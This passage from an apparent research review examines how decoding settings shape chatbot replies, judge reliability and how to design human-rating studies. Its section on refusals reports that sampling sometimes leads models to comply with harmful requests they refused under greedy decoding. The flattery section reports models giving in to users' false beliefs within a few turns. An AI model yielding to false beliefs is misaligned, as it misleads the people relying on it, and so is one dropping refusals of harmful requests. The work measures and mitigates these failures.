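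Averaging removes most of that noise. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled five scores per reply and took the mean. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation with human ratings was 0.666, compared with 0.635 for greedy scoring. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.641 and 0.593. Taking the median or the most common of the five scores helped less, because that usually discards the difference between a reply that always scores 4 and one whose scores are split between 4 and 5. The improvement comes from averaging, so it is compatible with Lin and Chen's finding, although the paper presents it as an advantage of sampling over deterministic scoring.

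When a judge's probabilities for each score are available, researchers can calculate the average score directly instead of sampling. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the most probable score, using four judges and two datasets of human preferences. The average identified the preferred reply more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored replies separately from 1 to 9 without first explaining their reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench, the larger dataset, from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent with GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

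Ties account for nearly all of that gain. The Llama judge's most probable scores were tied on 35 per cent of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the average score was higher for the right reply 69 per cent of the time. That adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points, close to the observed gain of 7.1. Two decoding methods often produce replies of similar quality, so a judge that often gives tied scores could easily miss a small difference between them.

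Asking the judge to reason before scoring can undo this benefit. Once a judge has written an argument for a score, it gives that score most of the probability, so the average is close to the most probable score. Wang and colleagues found that averaged scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. However, small judges often needed the reasoning when choosing the better of two replies.

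More recent work has varied the judge's temperature. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times each. The standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at a temperature of 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores still ranked the replies about equally well at all three temperatures. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement with people hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.

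A low temperature doesn't make different judges agree. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that the correlation between judges' scores for individual replies rarely exceeded 0.80, even at a temperature of 0, and hardly changed at higher temperatures. The disagreement must therefore come mainly from the judge models themselves.

### How judges rate replies at different temperatures

An automatic judge can be consistent and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each scored 300 replies from a tiny GPT-2 model three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of replies, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human ratings. For Qwen, the figures were 92.3 per cent and 0.340.

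The size of the judges' errors also depended on how GPT-2 had generated the replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Llama judge differed from people by an average of 32.0 points on low-temperature replies and 24.3 on high-temperature ones. Both judges tended to score too high overall, but Tiwari does not report the direction of the errors at each temperature. If the Llama judge tended to score too high at both temperatures, it favoured low-temperature replies by several points, enough to reverse a close comparison. GPT-2 is also a weak model, so these results may not show how judges treat replies from better ones.

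Evidence from a better model is more reassuring, but only about extreme temperatures. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the three responses to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalise incoherence. Three co-authors ranked the responses to 150 of the prompts without knowing the temperatures.

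The judges placed the response generated at temperature 1.5 last in 999 of their 1,000 rankings, and people did so on nearly every prompt. People had almost no preference between 0.3 and 0.8, but GPT-4o ranked 0.8 first on 293 prompts and 0.3 first on 217, with ties counted for both, and Gemini also leaned towards 0.8. A developer who relied on these judges would conclude that 0.8 is better.

Parupudi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the judges and the human majority, higher than the 0.77 between individual raters. High correlations are easy to reach here because the ranking has only three items and one is an obvious loser. Two rankings that both put the 1.5 setting last have a correlation of 1 if they order the other two the same way and 0.5 if they don't, so tossing a coin for the top two places would give an average of 0.75. The result confirms that judges can recognise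 incoherent text, which is much easier than choosing between two ordinary settings.

### Length and style

People tend to prefer longer replies, and automatic judges often have a stronger preference for them. *MTalk-Bench* measured a bias towards longer replies of 17.3 per cent in judge models and 12.9 per cent in people. But the bias varies between judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer replies and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

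Formatting can matter even more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared replies in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points, with replies in plain prose. Two people chose the markdown version in 57 per cent of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five automatic judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to them. With so few human verdicts, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the largest is unlikely to be.

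The widest disagreement between people and an automatic judge comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2 per cent of the time, while the judge preferred them 98.3 per cent of the time. The judge's scores were partly related to surface style. Across 120 stories, it tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging (the correlation between sentence length and engagement score was −0.70). The same judging method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so a judge validated once may not work on text from newer models.

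These biases distort a comparison of decoding methods only if the methods differ in the feature the judge favours, which they often do. Beam search made BlenderBot's replies too short, DoLa failed to end its replies, and a high temperature can presumably break up a neat list. Suppose people like two methods equally, but the first gives the longer reply to 70 per cent of prompts. If a judge chooses the longer reply 60 per cent of the time regardless of quality, the first method's win rate will be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent. Length alone would then produce a lead more than half as large as the one contrastive decoding's AlpacaEval score implies over greedy decoding.

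Yamauchi and colleagues note that a later version, AlpacaEval 2.0, aims to reduce length bias. However, adjusting for length is not enough to fix a poor judge. In Tiwari's study, it changed the Llama judge's correlation with human judgements from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364, so most of the disagreement had some other cause.

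## Why decoding changes helpfulness and tone, and why chat training weakens the effect

A decoding method can change a reply's length and formatting, which influence both human and automatic judges, without changing the model. It can also change how the reply opens, how often the chatbot repeats itself and how many mistakes it makes. Chat training weakens these effects because it leaves fewer likely tokens to choose from.

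### From token choice to a reader's impression

Decoding affects what people think of a chatbot only if it changes the replies and people respond to that change. The table shows which of these steps have experimental support.

| Feature of the replies | Does decoding change it? | Do people respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | Shown for refusals | Mostly inference |
| Length and stopping | Shown | Shown |
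| Repetition | Shown | Shown |
| Rare words | Shown | Shown, but the effect is small |
| Factual slips | Shown for exam questions | Inference |
| Variation between turns | Shown for repeated requests | Inference |

Repetition is the best-supported explanation for why decoding affects human judgements. See and colleagues reduced repetition through decoding alone, and users' ratings improved on every question. In the same study, a moderate preference for rarer words made conversations slightly more enjoyable, but an extreme preference produced nonsense.

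A reply's length depends on when the decoding method selects the end token. If a model has just finished a sentence and gives the end token a probability of 30 per cent and every other token at most 10 per cent, greedy decoding stops there. Sampling at a temperature of 1 continues 70 per cent of the time, and if the odds are the same after every sentence, its replies will average 3.3 sentences. But if one continuation, such as "However", had a probability of 40 per cent, greedy decoding would also continue, so neither method always gives the longer reply. People notice differences in length, at least when replies are very short. In the BlenderBot experiments, readers strongly preferred replies with a minimum of 20 tokens.

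Factual slips can arise in a similar way. If a model gives the correct year of a battle a probability of 60 per cent and various wrong years the rest, greedy decoding is always right and sampling is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the most probable year is wrong, greedy decoding always gives that wrong year, while sampling is occasionally right. It is less clear that such slips affect ratings. Participants in the first min-p study gave high marks to a story with broken sentences, and a wrong date is much harder to spot.

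### An example with three openings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a task it can only partly do. The chatbot begins its reply with "Sure" (probability 0.55), "I'm sorry" (0.30) or "It depends" (0.15). For simplicity, suppose also that each opening is a single token and that the chatbot draws independently from the same probabilities in each of ten turns.

| Method | "Sure" | "I'm sorry" | "It depends" | At least one apology in ten turns |
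|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 91% |
| Temperature 1 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 97% |
| Temperature 2 | 44% | 33% | 23% | 98% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 99% |

With greedy decoding, the chatbot never apologises. At a temperature of 1, it apologises in 30 per cent of replies, so the chance of ten replies without an apology is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 removes more than a quarter of the apologies, but a user will still almost certainly see one in ten turns. Top-p sampling produces more apologies than plain sampling because it removes the option "It depends" and shares its probability between the other two options.

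The opening also affects the rest of the reply. A chatbot that starts with "Sure" will probably go on to attempt the task, while one that starts with "I'm sorry" will probably explain why it can't. A single random draw can therefore determine whether a reply seems helpful.

Greedy decoding is consistent when the prompt stays the same, but it can be erratic when the wording changes. Suppose a chatbot gives "Sure" a probability of 0.46 and "I'm sorry" 0.44, and a slight rewording of the request swaps the two figures. With greedy decoding, the chatbot goes from never apologising to always apologising, while with sampling its rate of apologising rises only from 44% to 46%.

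Turns in a real conversation are not independent. Meta's chatbots tended to copy the style of their earlier replies, so a chatbot that opens one reply with "Sure" will probably keep doing so. The probability of a conversation without apologies would then be higher than in the table. It is also unclear whether users mind an occasional change of tone, since the live studies did not test this separately.

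### How chat training narrows the choice

Shi and colleagues found that the average entropy of the next token on news prompts was more than three quarters lower in a chat-tuned model than in its base model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a paper they later revised, turn entropy into a "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The formula is

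B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole reply, given the prompt, and N is the number of tokens in it. In the earlier film example, the single next word had an entropy of 1.27, so B is exp(1.27) = 3.6. The model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.6 equally likely words.

Calculating H exactly would require the probability of every possible reply. Yang and colleagues instead averaged over 50 replies to each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1 with p = 0.9. For long replies, they used the average negative log probability of the chosen tokens, which gets closer to the average entropy as the text gets longer.

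Chat tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as tenfold at the start of a reply, for example from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for the first ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, equally likely openings, and the chat-tuned model would have 1.2¹⁰, or about six. Top-p or min-p sampling can remove very little from such a narrow distribution.

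The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply went on, in both base and chat-tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a reply with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Models therefore seem to narrow their choices by continuing from their own text, and chat tuning adds to this by starting them at a lower branching factor.

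Unexpected information can widen the model's choice of next tokens again. In one test, the branching factor was higher after a message saying that an event had spoiled part of the model's plan than after one reporting normal progress. The difference was smaller in heavily tuned models. Decoding may therefore matter more just after a user says something surprising, but nobody appears to have tested this with ratings.

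### What an opening such as "Sure" does to a base model

Yang and colleagues suspect that chat tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with stock words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write replies. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller chat-tuned Llama 3 8B supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the large model's branching factor then dropped.

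The small model took over where the large one was least certain, so part of the drop in branching factor may come from skipping the most uncertain steps. But inserting arbitrary text would not have the same effect, since random tokens raised the branching factor. The experiment reasonably supports the idea that a few opening words can make the rest of a reply much more predictable, though it does not rule out other effects of chat tuning.

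### Do the settings still matter after chat training?

If a low branching factor leaves a decoding method little to choose from, changing the settings should matter less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and maths exam questions, which models answered after writing out their reasoning. The table compares common settings (a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.9) with plain sampling at a temperature of 1. The branching factors come from another test that used the common settings on the same set of questions.

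| Model | Branching factor | Correct, common settings | Correct, plain sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, chat-tuned | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, trained to reason at length | 1.23 | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

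In Yang and colleagues' results, chat tuning reduced the drop in Llama's scores across decoding settings at both model sizes, but only the large chat-tuned model was nearly unaffected by the settings. The smaller chat-tuned model's score fell by 20 per cent, slightly more than the 70B base model's. This contradicts their conclusion that decoding settings change the scores of chat-tuned models by less than 10 per cent.

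The branching factor accounts for the results somewhat better than whether a model is base or chat-tuned. The two models with a branching factor of 1.31 lost nearly the same share of their scores, and the model at 1.35 lost the most. The reasoning model is an exception, with the lowest branching factor but a larger drop than the 70B chat model. Five models are too few to confirm the pattern, and exam accuracy is at best indirect evidence of how helpful people find a reply.

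In another experiment in the paper, Yang and colleagues kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of the reasoning model's answers, sampled new continuations and found that accuracy dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that the model had committed to one line of reasoning, but new continuations drawn from the same probabilities should be correct as often, on average, as the originals. The drop must therefore have another cause, such as a difference in the settings or the scoring.

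### Why preference training favours typical replies

Part of the narrowing may come from the people whose ratings developers use in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that training strengthens this tendency. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then modelled the helpfulness rating as

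r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p(y) + noise

where r_true is the reply's real usefulness and p(y) is its probability under a base model. If people had no preference for typical text, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

This is good evidence that ratings rise with typicality, but some of the measured "bias" could be sound judgement. When two replies are equally correct, a clear, well-organised one may be both more predictable and more useful than a muddled one. The result is also compatible with the likelihood trap, because answers to questions are rarely as repetitive as the passages that raters disliked in that case.

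Putting this expression for r(y) into the earlier formula for the ideal outcome of preference training, p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) with penalty strength β, gives

p(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

When several replies are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving only p(y)^γ. This has the same form as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole replies instead of single tokens.

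Suppose that the three openings lead to equally useful replies and that each opening can stand for its whole reply. If γ is 2, training raises the probability of "Sure" from 55 to 73 per cent, as a temperature of 0.5 did. If γ is 6, "Sure" reaches 97 per cent and "I'm sorry" falls to 2.6 per cent. Sampling at a temperature of 1 then produces at least one apology in 23 per cent of ten-turn conversations, compared with 97 per cent before training. Greedy decoding and sampling now give the same opening almost every time, so a reader would find it hard to tell them apart.

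The value of γ is unknown. The researchers estimated α from log probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply, so the estimate can't go directly into the formula. If the per-token values are averages over a reply's tokens, the sharpening of a long reply could be much weaker than it would be with an α of 0.57 in the formula.

Researchers also disagree about which stage of training narrows the outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it. After the full training, for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions, all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Yang and colleagues found that training on demonstrations reduced the branching factor of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model more than training on preferences did, by 42 per cent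 compared with 21. For the 13-billion-parameter version, training on preferences had the larger effect, at 26 per cent compared with 15.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the measures differ. A model can lose many possible wordings and still express the same range of meanings. Further training also does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models produce more varied output than the texts they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

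*Verbalized Sampling* introduces a prompting technique of the same name to recover variety. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with the ordinary request and 3.01 with the new one. Most of that gain came from requesting several jokes, which scored 2.93 without probabilities. For stories, requesting several without probabilities barely raised the score, from 2.74 to 2.76, while asking for probabilities raised it to 3.06. The paper also reports that the technique works alongside changes to temperature, top-p and min-p.

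### Repeated stories

If preference training has removed most of the alternatives, changing the temperature should add little variety to stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested this with 44 writing prompts from Reddit. Annotators read three stories written for the same prompt and judged which of the last two had a narrative more similar to the first. When the first story came from a language model, they chose a different model's story over a person's 91 per cent of the time.

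For the decoding test, D K and Hatzel used three versions of OLMo 3 7B, one saved after each stage of chat training (demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning). Each version wrote stories at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, combined with four values of p from 0.85 to 1. A small judge model then chose the more similar story in each comparison.

Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature clearly affected the version trained only on demonstrations but hardly changed the versions with preference training. For the demonstrations-only version, the judge chose that version's own second story as the closer match in 99.2 per cent of comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and in 76.9 per cent at 1.0. Even at 1.0, the judge rarely found that version's stories closer to a person's story than to another model's.

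All three versions come from one small model, and the judge agreed with human annotators only 77 per cent of the time. The tests also stopped at a temperature of 1, so they don't rule out more variety at higher temperatures. Within the range most chatbots use, however, the results fit the idea that preference training limits how much temperature can change the output.

Some repetition comes from particular training examples. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. A higher temperature could make Elias less frequent, but it would not specify which name the model should use instead. Instructions also have limits. When D K and Hatzel told models to write stories as different as possible from all the earlier ones, the new stories were still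 much closer to other models' stories than to people's.

### Refusals at different temperatures

Refusals show the importance of opening words most clearly, because they tend to begin with a small set of phrases. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small chat-tuned models the same harmful requests several times at temperatures from 0 to 1. Most requests got the same kind of response every time. The share of requests whose outcome changed between runs generally grew with temperature, but only slightly. The rate of full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, possibly because some replies became less coherent.

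The models were least consistent on requests where the right response is debatable, especially those involving copyrighted text. Some changes appeared even under greedy decoding. Larsen attributes them to small numerical differences between runs and to inconsistent classification of the responses by the judge model.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models at higher temperatures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. The models still refused most of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding, but they answered a minority of them. The paper's remedy starts each reply with greedy decoding and checks whether the first few tokens match a known refusal opening. If they do and the reply continues as a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards the attempt and samples a new reply at the chosen temperature. This preserved nearly all the refusals and left most other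 replies as varied as before, with very little delay.

### Personality, emotion and flattery

Evidence that temperature changes a chatbot's expressed personality is weak. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) had six models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness showed no significant change.

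If each correlation comes from 21 points, one per temperature, only the result for neuroticism remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing five traits. Even that result may only reflect more random answers at higher temperatures. The models answered with a single number from 1 to 5, and completely random answers would average 3 on every trait. A high temperature therefore pulls unusually high or low scores towards 3, without making the chatbot calmer or more outgoing in conversation.

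*Beacon* (2025) tested three chat models and reported drift in style and tone at moderate temperatures. At high temperatures, two of the models stopped following the required format, while the third followed it more reliably. But the test only asked each model to name the better of two responses, A or B, so it is weak evidence about the tone of ordinary replies.

Direct measurements of empathy at different temperatures are hard to find. The closest are the emotion surveys by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in which raising the temperature did not correct the models' clearest mistake. Americans in the human study expressed emotions such as pride more strongly than emotions such as friendliness, but all six models did the reverse when answering as Americans, and did so again at high temperature. By contrast, writing the prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas in English instead of Spanish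 brought all six models' answers closer to the human findings overall.

Temperature also made no clear difference to flattery, meaning giving in to a user who is wrong. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who defended a false belief for up to 25 turns. They repeated the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro at four temperatures, using 100 false beliefs each time.

| Temperature | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
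|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 47% | 91% |

The 25-turn figures were already too high to rise much, but the five-turn figures could have risen or fallen. With 100 beliefs, the test could easily have missed a difference of several points. The choice of model mattered much more. Within 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 65 per cent of the false beliefs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 97 per cent.

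## How to design a comparison of decoding methods

Most human evaluations of chat-tuned models under different decoding methods cover a single prompt or at most a couple of hundred pairs of replies, too few to detect the small differences expected at ordinary settings. A better study needs more prompts and some planning, but no unusual methods. Suppose a team wants to know whether top-p sampling, with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, produces more helpful replies than greedy decoding in one chat-tuned model that the team can download and run.

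### Settling the question first

Whether replies are "more helpful" depends on what people prefer, so the team needs people to compare them. MAUVE and similar metrics can't replace these comparisons because they measure resemblance to human text. To find out whether the chatbot's spread of answers matched people's, the team would instead need many people's answers to the same prompts.

Before collecting any ratings, the team should write down which measure will be its main result. Here it is the win rate of top-p on helpfulness, with each tie counted as half a win. The team can also measure tone, accuracy and other qualities as secondary results. If it doesn't choose the main result in advance, it could measure ten things and report the one that came out best, which is the multiple-testing problem from the min-p dispute.

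The mix of prompts can change which method looks better. Suppose top-p beats greedy decoding in 60 per cent of comparisons on creative writing and 45 per cent on factual questions. With equal numbers of each, its overall win rate is 52.5 per cent. If 80 per cent of the prompts are factual, it is 48 per cent, and greedy decoding looks better. The mix should therefore resemble the requests the chatbot will receive, and the team should also report results for each kind of prompt separately.

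### What has to stay the same

Both methods must use the same model weights, numerical precision, system prompt and chat template. The chat template is the set of hidden markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The wrong template may make a chat-tuned model's replies much worse, and it could affect one method more than the other.

The length limit should be generous. If greedy replies average 180 tokens and top-p replies average 220, a limit of 200 would cut off more of the top-p replies, and raters would reasonably mark the truncated replies down.

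Default settings are easy to overlook. If the software applies a model's recommended settings automatically, a test of "top-p at 0.9" may also include a top-k cutoff that the researchers didn't choose. Researchers can check their setup by requesting greedy decoding in two ways, once with a temperature of 0 and once with k = 1, which should produce nearly identical replies. This check would have exposed the unexplained baseline in the text-message comparison by Furniturewala and colleagues.

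### Tuning on separate prompts

The team is comparing one specific configuration with another, so it has nothing to tune. It would need to tune if it wanted to claim that top-p in general is better than another method, such as min-p. It should then try the same number of settings for each method, say five, on prompts reserved for tuning. The best setting for each method should be compared on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates how good that setting is.

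Equal budgets address a different problem. The more settings a team tries for a method, the more likely they are to find one that really is better. Greedy decoding has no setting to adjust, so a comparison with it can't have equal budgets. The team can only report how many settings they tried for the other method.

Judges should also compare the two methods directly. The min-p team instead had a judge model compare every method with plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues object that a judge's preferences may not be transitive, so it may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. An indirect comparison is also less precise. If a team splits its judgements evenly between two comparisons with a shared baseline, and the errors are independent, the difference between the two win rates has about twice the standard error of a direct comparison. The team would need about four times as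 many judgements to match the direct comparison's precision.

### Several replies to each prompt

Greedy decoding produces essentially one reply to each prompt, but top-p samples from a distribution of replies. If a team draws one top-p reply and shows it to ten raters, the team learns a lot about that reply and much less about top-p. It is better to draw ten replies and have a different rater compare each with the greedy reply.

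Drawing ten replies per prompt also helps the team find rare failures. If 2 per cent of top-p replies contain something absurd or harmful, the team would expect to see three such replies with one draw for each of 150 prompts, and thirty with ten draws. Even if all of these replies lost, they would lower the win rate by only about one point, so the team should count serious failures separately.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue for repeated sampling because a model defines a distribution of replies, and a single greedy reply hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. They also note that evaluation frameworks increasingly recommend sampling repeatedly and reporting the variance of the results along with the mean.

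### Blind paired ratings

Each rater sees a user's message and two replies, labelled A and B. The software randomises the order of the replies, and raters know nothing about the decoding methods. No rater sees the same message twice, because they would recognise the reply from greedy decoding the second time.

Helpfulness and tone need separate questions, such as "Which reply would be more useful to the person who wrote this message?" and "Which reply has a more suitable tone?", because raters might find a correct answer more helpful even if its tone is cold. Raters who have just chosen one reply for helpfulness may also favour it for tone, so the team could give the two questions to different raters, or at least vary their order.

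Raters should have a "no difference" option. On short factual questions, the two methods will sometimes produce exactly the same text. The team can record these pairs as ties without showing them to anyone, but should not drop them, because that would exaggerate how much the choice of method matters to users. If half of all pairs are identical, a clear preference among the rest applies to only half of the replies users would see.

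Accuracy needs a separate check because most raters will not notice errors such as a wrong date. Someone with a reference answer should mark each factual reply as right or wrong, again without knowing which method produced it.

### Whole conversations

Single replies can't show whether a chatbot repeats itself from turn to turn, so the team also needs people to talk with it. Each participant could bring two real problems of their own and discuss one with each version for at least ten turns. The software would assign the versions to the problems at random and vary which version came first. Afterwards, participants would say which conversation helped more and whether they got what they needed.

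Conversations diverge after the first reply, so the team can't compare them turn by turn. Each participant therefore contributes only one comparison, however many turns they type. Collecting many comparisons takes many participants, so this part of the study can realistically aim to detect only larger differences. Detecting a win rate of 60 per cent would take about 190 participants.

### How many judgements the study needs

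For single replies, suppose the team wants to detect a true win rate of 55 per cent. They test at the 5 per cent level and want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the true win rate is 55 per cent. The number of independent judgements they need is

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. The answer depends heavily on the size of the difference. A win rate of 60 per cent needs about 190 judgements, and one of 52 per cent needs about 4,900. The min-k study, with 200 pairs, could reliably detect only a difference of around 10 points.

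Ties increase the number of judgements the team needs. If raters choose "no difference" 30 per cent of the time and top-p wins 55 per cent of the other comparisons, the team needs about 1,120.

The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, but judgements about the same prompt usually are not. If the greedy reply to one prompt contains an obvious mistake, nearly all ten raters will choose the top-p reply. With m judgements per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the team must multiply the total by

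1 + (m − 1) × ρ

which is called the design effect. With ten judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.9, so the study needs about 1,490 judgements instead of 780. The table shows other ways to reach the same power with the same correlation.

| Judgements per prompt | Prompts | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 2 | 431 | 862 |
| 5 | 220 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 149 | 1,490 |
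| 50 | 93 | 4,650 |

The team would need at least about 78 prompts, however many judgements it collected on each. If good prompts were freely available, one judgement on each of 783 prompts would be the most efficient way to estimate the average win rate. Ten judgements per prompt makes sense when prompts are hard to produce, for example because each needs a checked reference answer, or when the team wants to see how much replies to the same prompt vary.

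The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot study can replace it with an estimate. If the correlation were 0.3, a design with ten judgements per prompt would need about 2,900 judgements in total. The team should keep to whatever total it chooses, because checking the results at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 per cent.

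### Separate effects for prompts, raters and draws

Prompts are not the only source of shared error. Some raters may generally favour longer or livelier replies, and a particular top-p reply may be unusually good or bad. A mixed-effects model estimates these influences together. If P is the probability that rater j prefers the k-th top-p reply to prompt i, one version is

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢₖ + d × s

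where μ is top-p's general advantage, a is the effect of the prompt, b that of the rater and c that of the random draw. The effects a, b and c vary around zero. The last term allows for a preference for whichever reply comes first, with s equal to 1 if the top-p reply is first and −1 if it is second.

If μ is 0.2 and everything else is zero, P is 55 per cent. Suppose the prompt suits top-p (a = 0.4), the rater slightly prefers greedy replies (b = −0.1) and the draw is unlucky (c = −0.7). The total is then −0.2, and P falls to 45 per cent. One such judgement is weak evidence about μ, so the study needs many prompts, raters and draws.

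For planning, it is easier to work with the win rate itself. Its variance is approximately

V(prompt) / prompts + V(draw) / replies + V(rater) / raters + V(rest) / judgements

where each V is the variance that one source adds to a single judgement, and "replies" means the total number of top-p replies. Extra judgements of the same replies reduce only the last term. The table assumes that prompts and draws each account for 10 per cent of the variance of a single judgement, raters for 2 per cent and everything else for 78 per cent. Every design has 150 raters and 1,500 judgements.

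| Prompts | Top-p replies per prompt | Judgements per reply | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 150 | 1 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 3 | 500 | 18.3 points |

The last design resembles the original min-p study, in which everyone rated the same three stories per setting, all from one prompt. With these figures, even an 80 per cent win rate would not be convincing evidence about other prompts.

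Detecting a 55 per cent win rate with 80 per cent power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. The first design's standard error is slightly larger than this because it includes differences between raters, which the simpler calculation ignored. About 165 prompts would be enough.

A team that doesn't want to fit a mixed-effects model can average the judgements for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages. If 150 prompt averages have a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error is 22 / √150, or 1.8 points. This accounts for judgements that share a prompt or draw, but not for raters who judge several prompts.

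### Comparing a method with itself

To check the raters, Zhang and colleagues ran an A/A test that sent the same passages to two groups. A team comparing decoding methods can also check the rest of its procedure by including comparisons between two top-p replies to the same prompt. One reply comes from the software used for the top-p condition, and the other comes from the software used for the greedy condition, with only the decoding setting changed to top-p.

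The true win rate is then exactly 50 per cent. With 400 such comparisons, each using new draws, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A result of 57 per cent would strongly suggest a fault, such as a length limit that applies to only one condition or a program that always shows the same condition first.

The A/A comparisons also show how often raters choose "no difference" between replies from the same source. If they choose it 25 per cent of the time in those comparisons and 26 per cent when comparing top-p with greedy decoding, they probably notice little difference between the methods.

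### Length and diversity

The team should report the average length of replies under each method, how often the top-p reply was the longer one, and how many replies reached the length limit. They should also report how much the ten top-p replies to each prompt differ in wording and in substance. Greedy decoding will score close to zero here by design. A small loss of helpfulness might be acceptable for more variety in a story-writing app, but probably not in one that gives tax advice.

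Whether to adjust the win rate for length is a harder question. Suppose the top-p reply is longer in 70 per cent of pairs. It wins 60 per cent of those pairs and 45 per cent of the pairs in which it is shorter. Its overall win rate is

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 55.5 per cent

If each method had the longer reply equally often, and nothing else changed, the figure would be 52.5 per cent. Subtracting the 3-point difference as length bias could remove a real benefit, because the decoding method caused the difference in length and users would receive the longer replies. For example, the extra text might be a recipe step that the other reply left out, which would make top-p more helpful.

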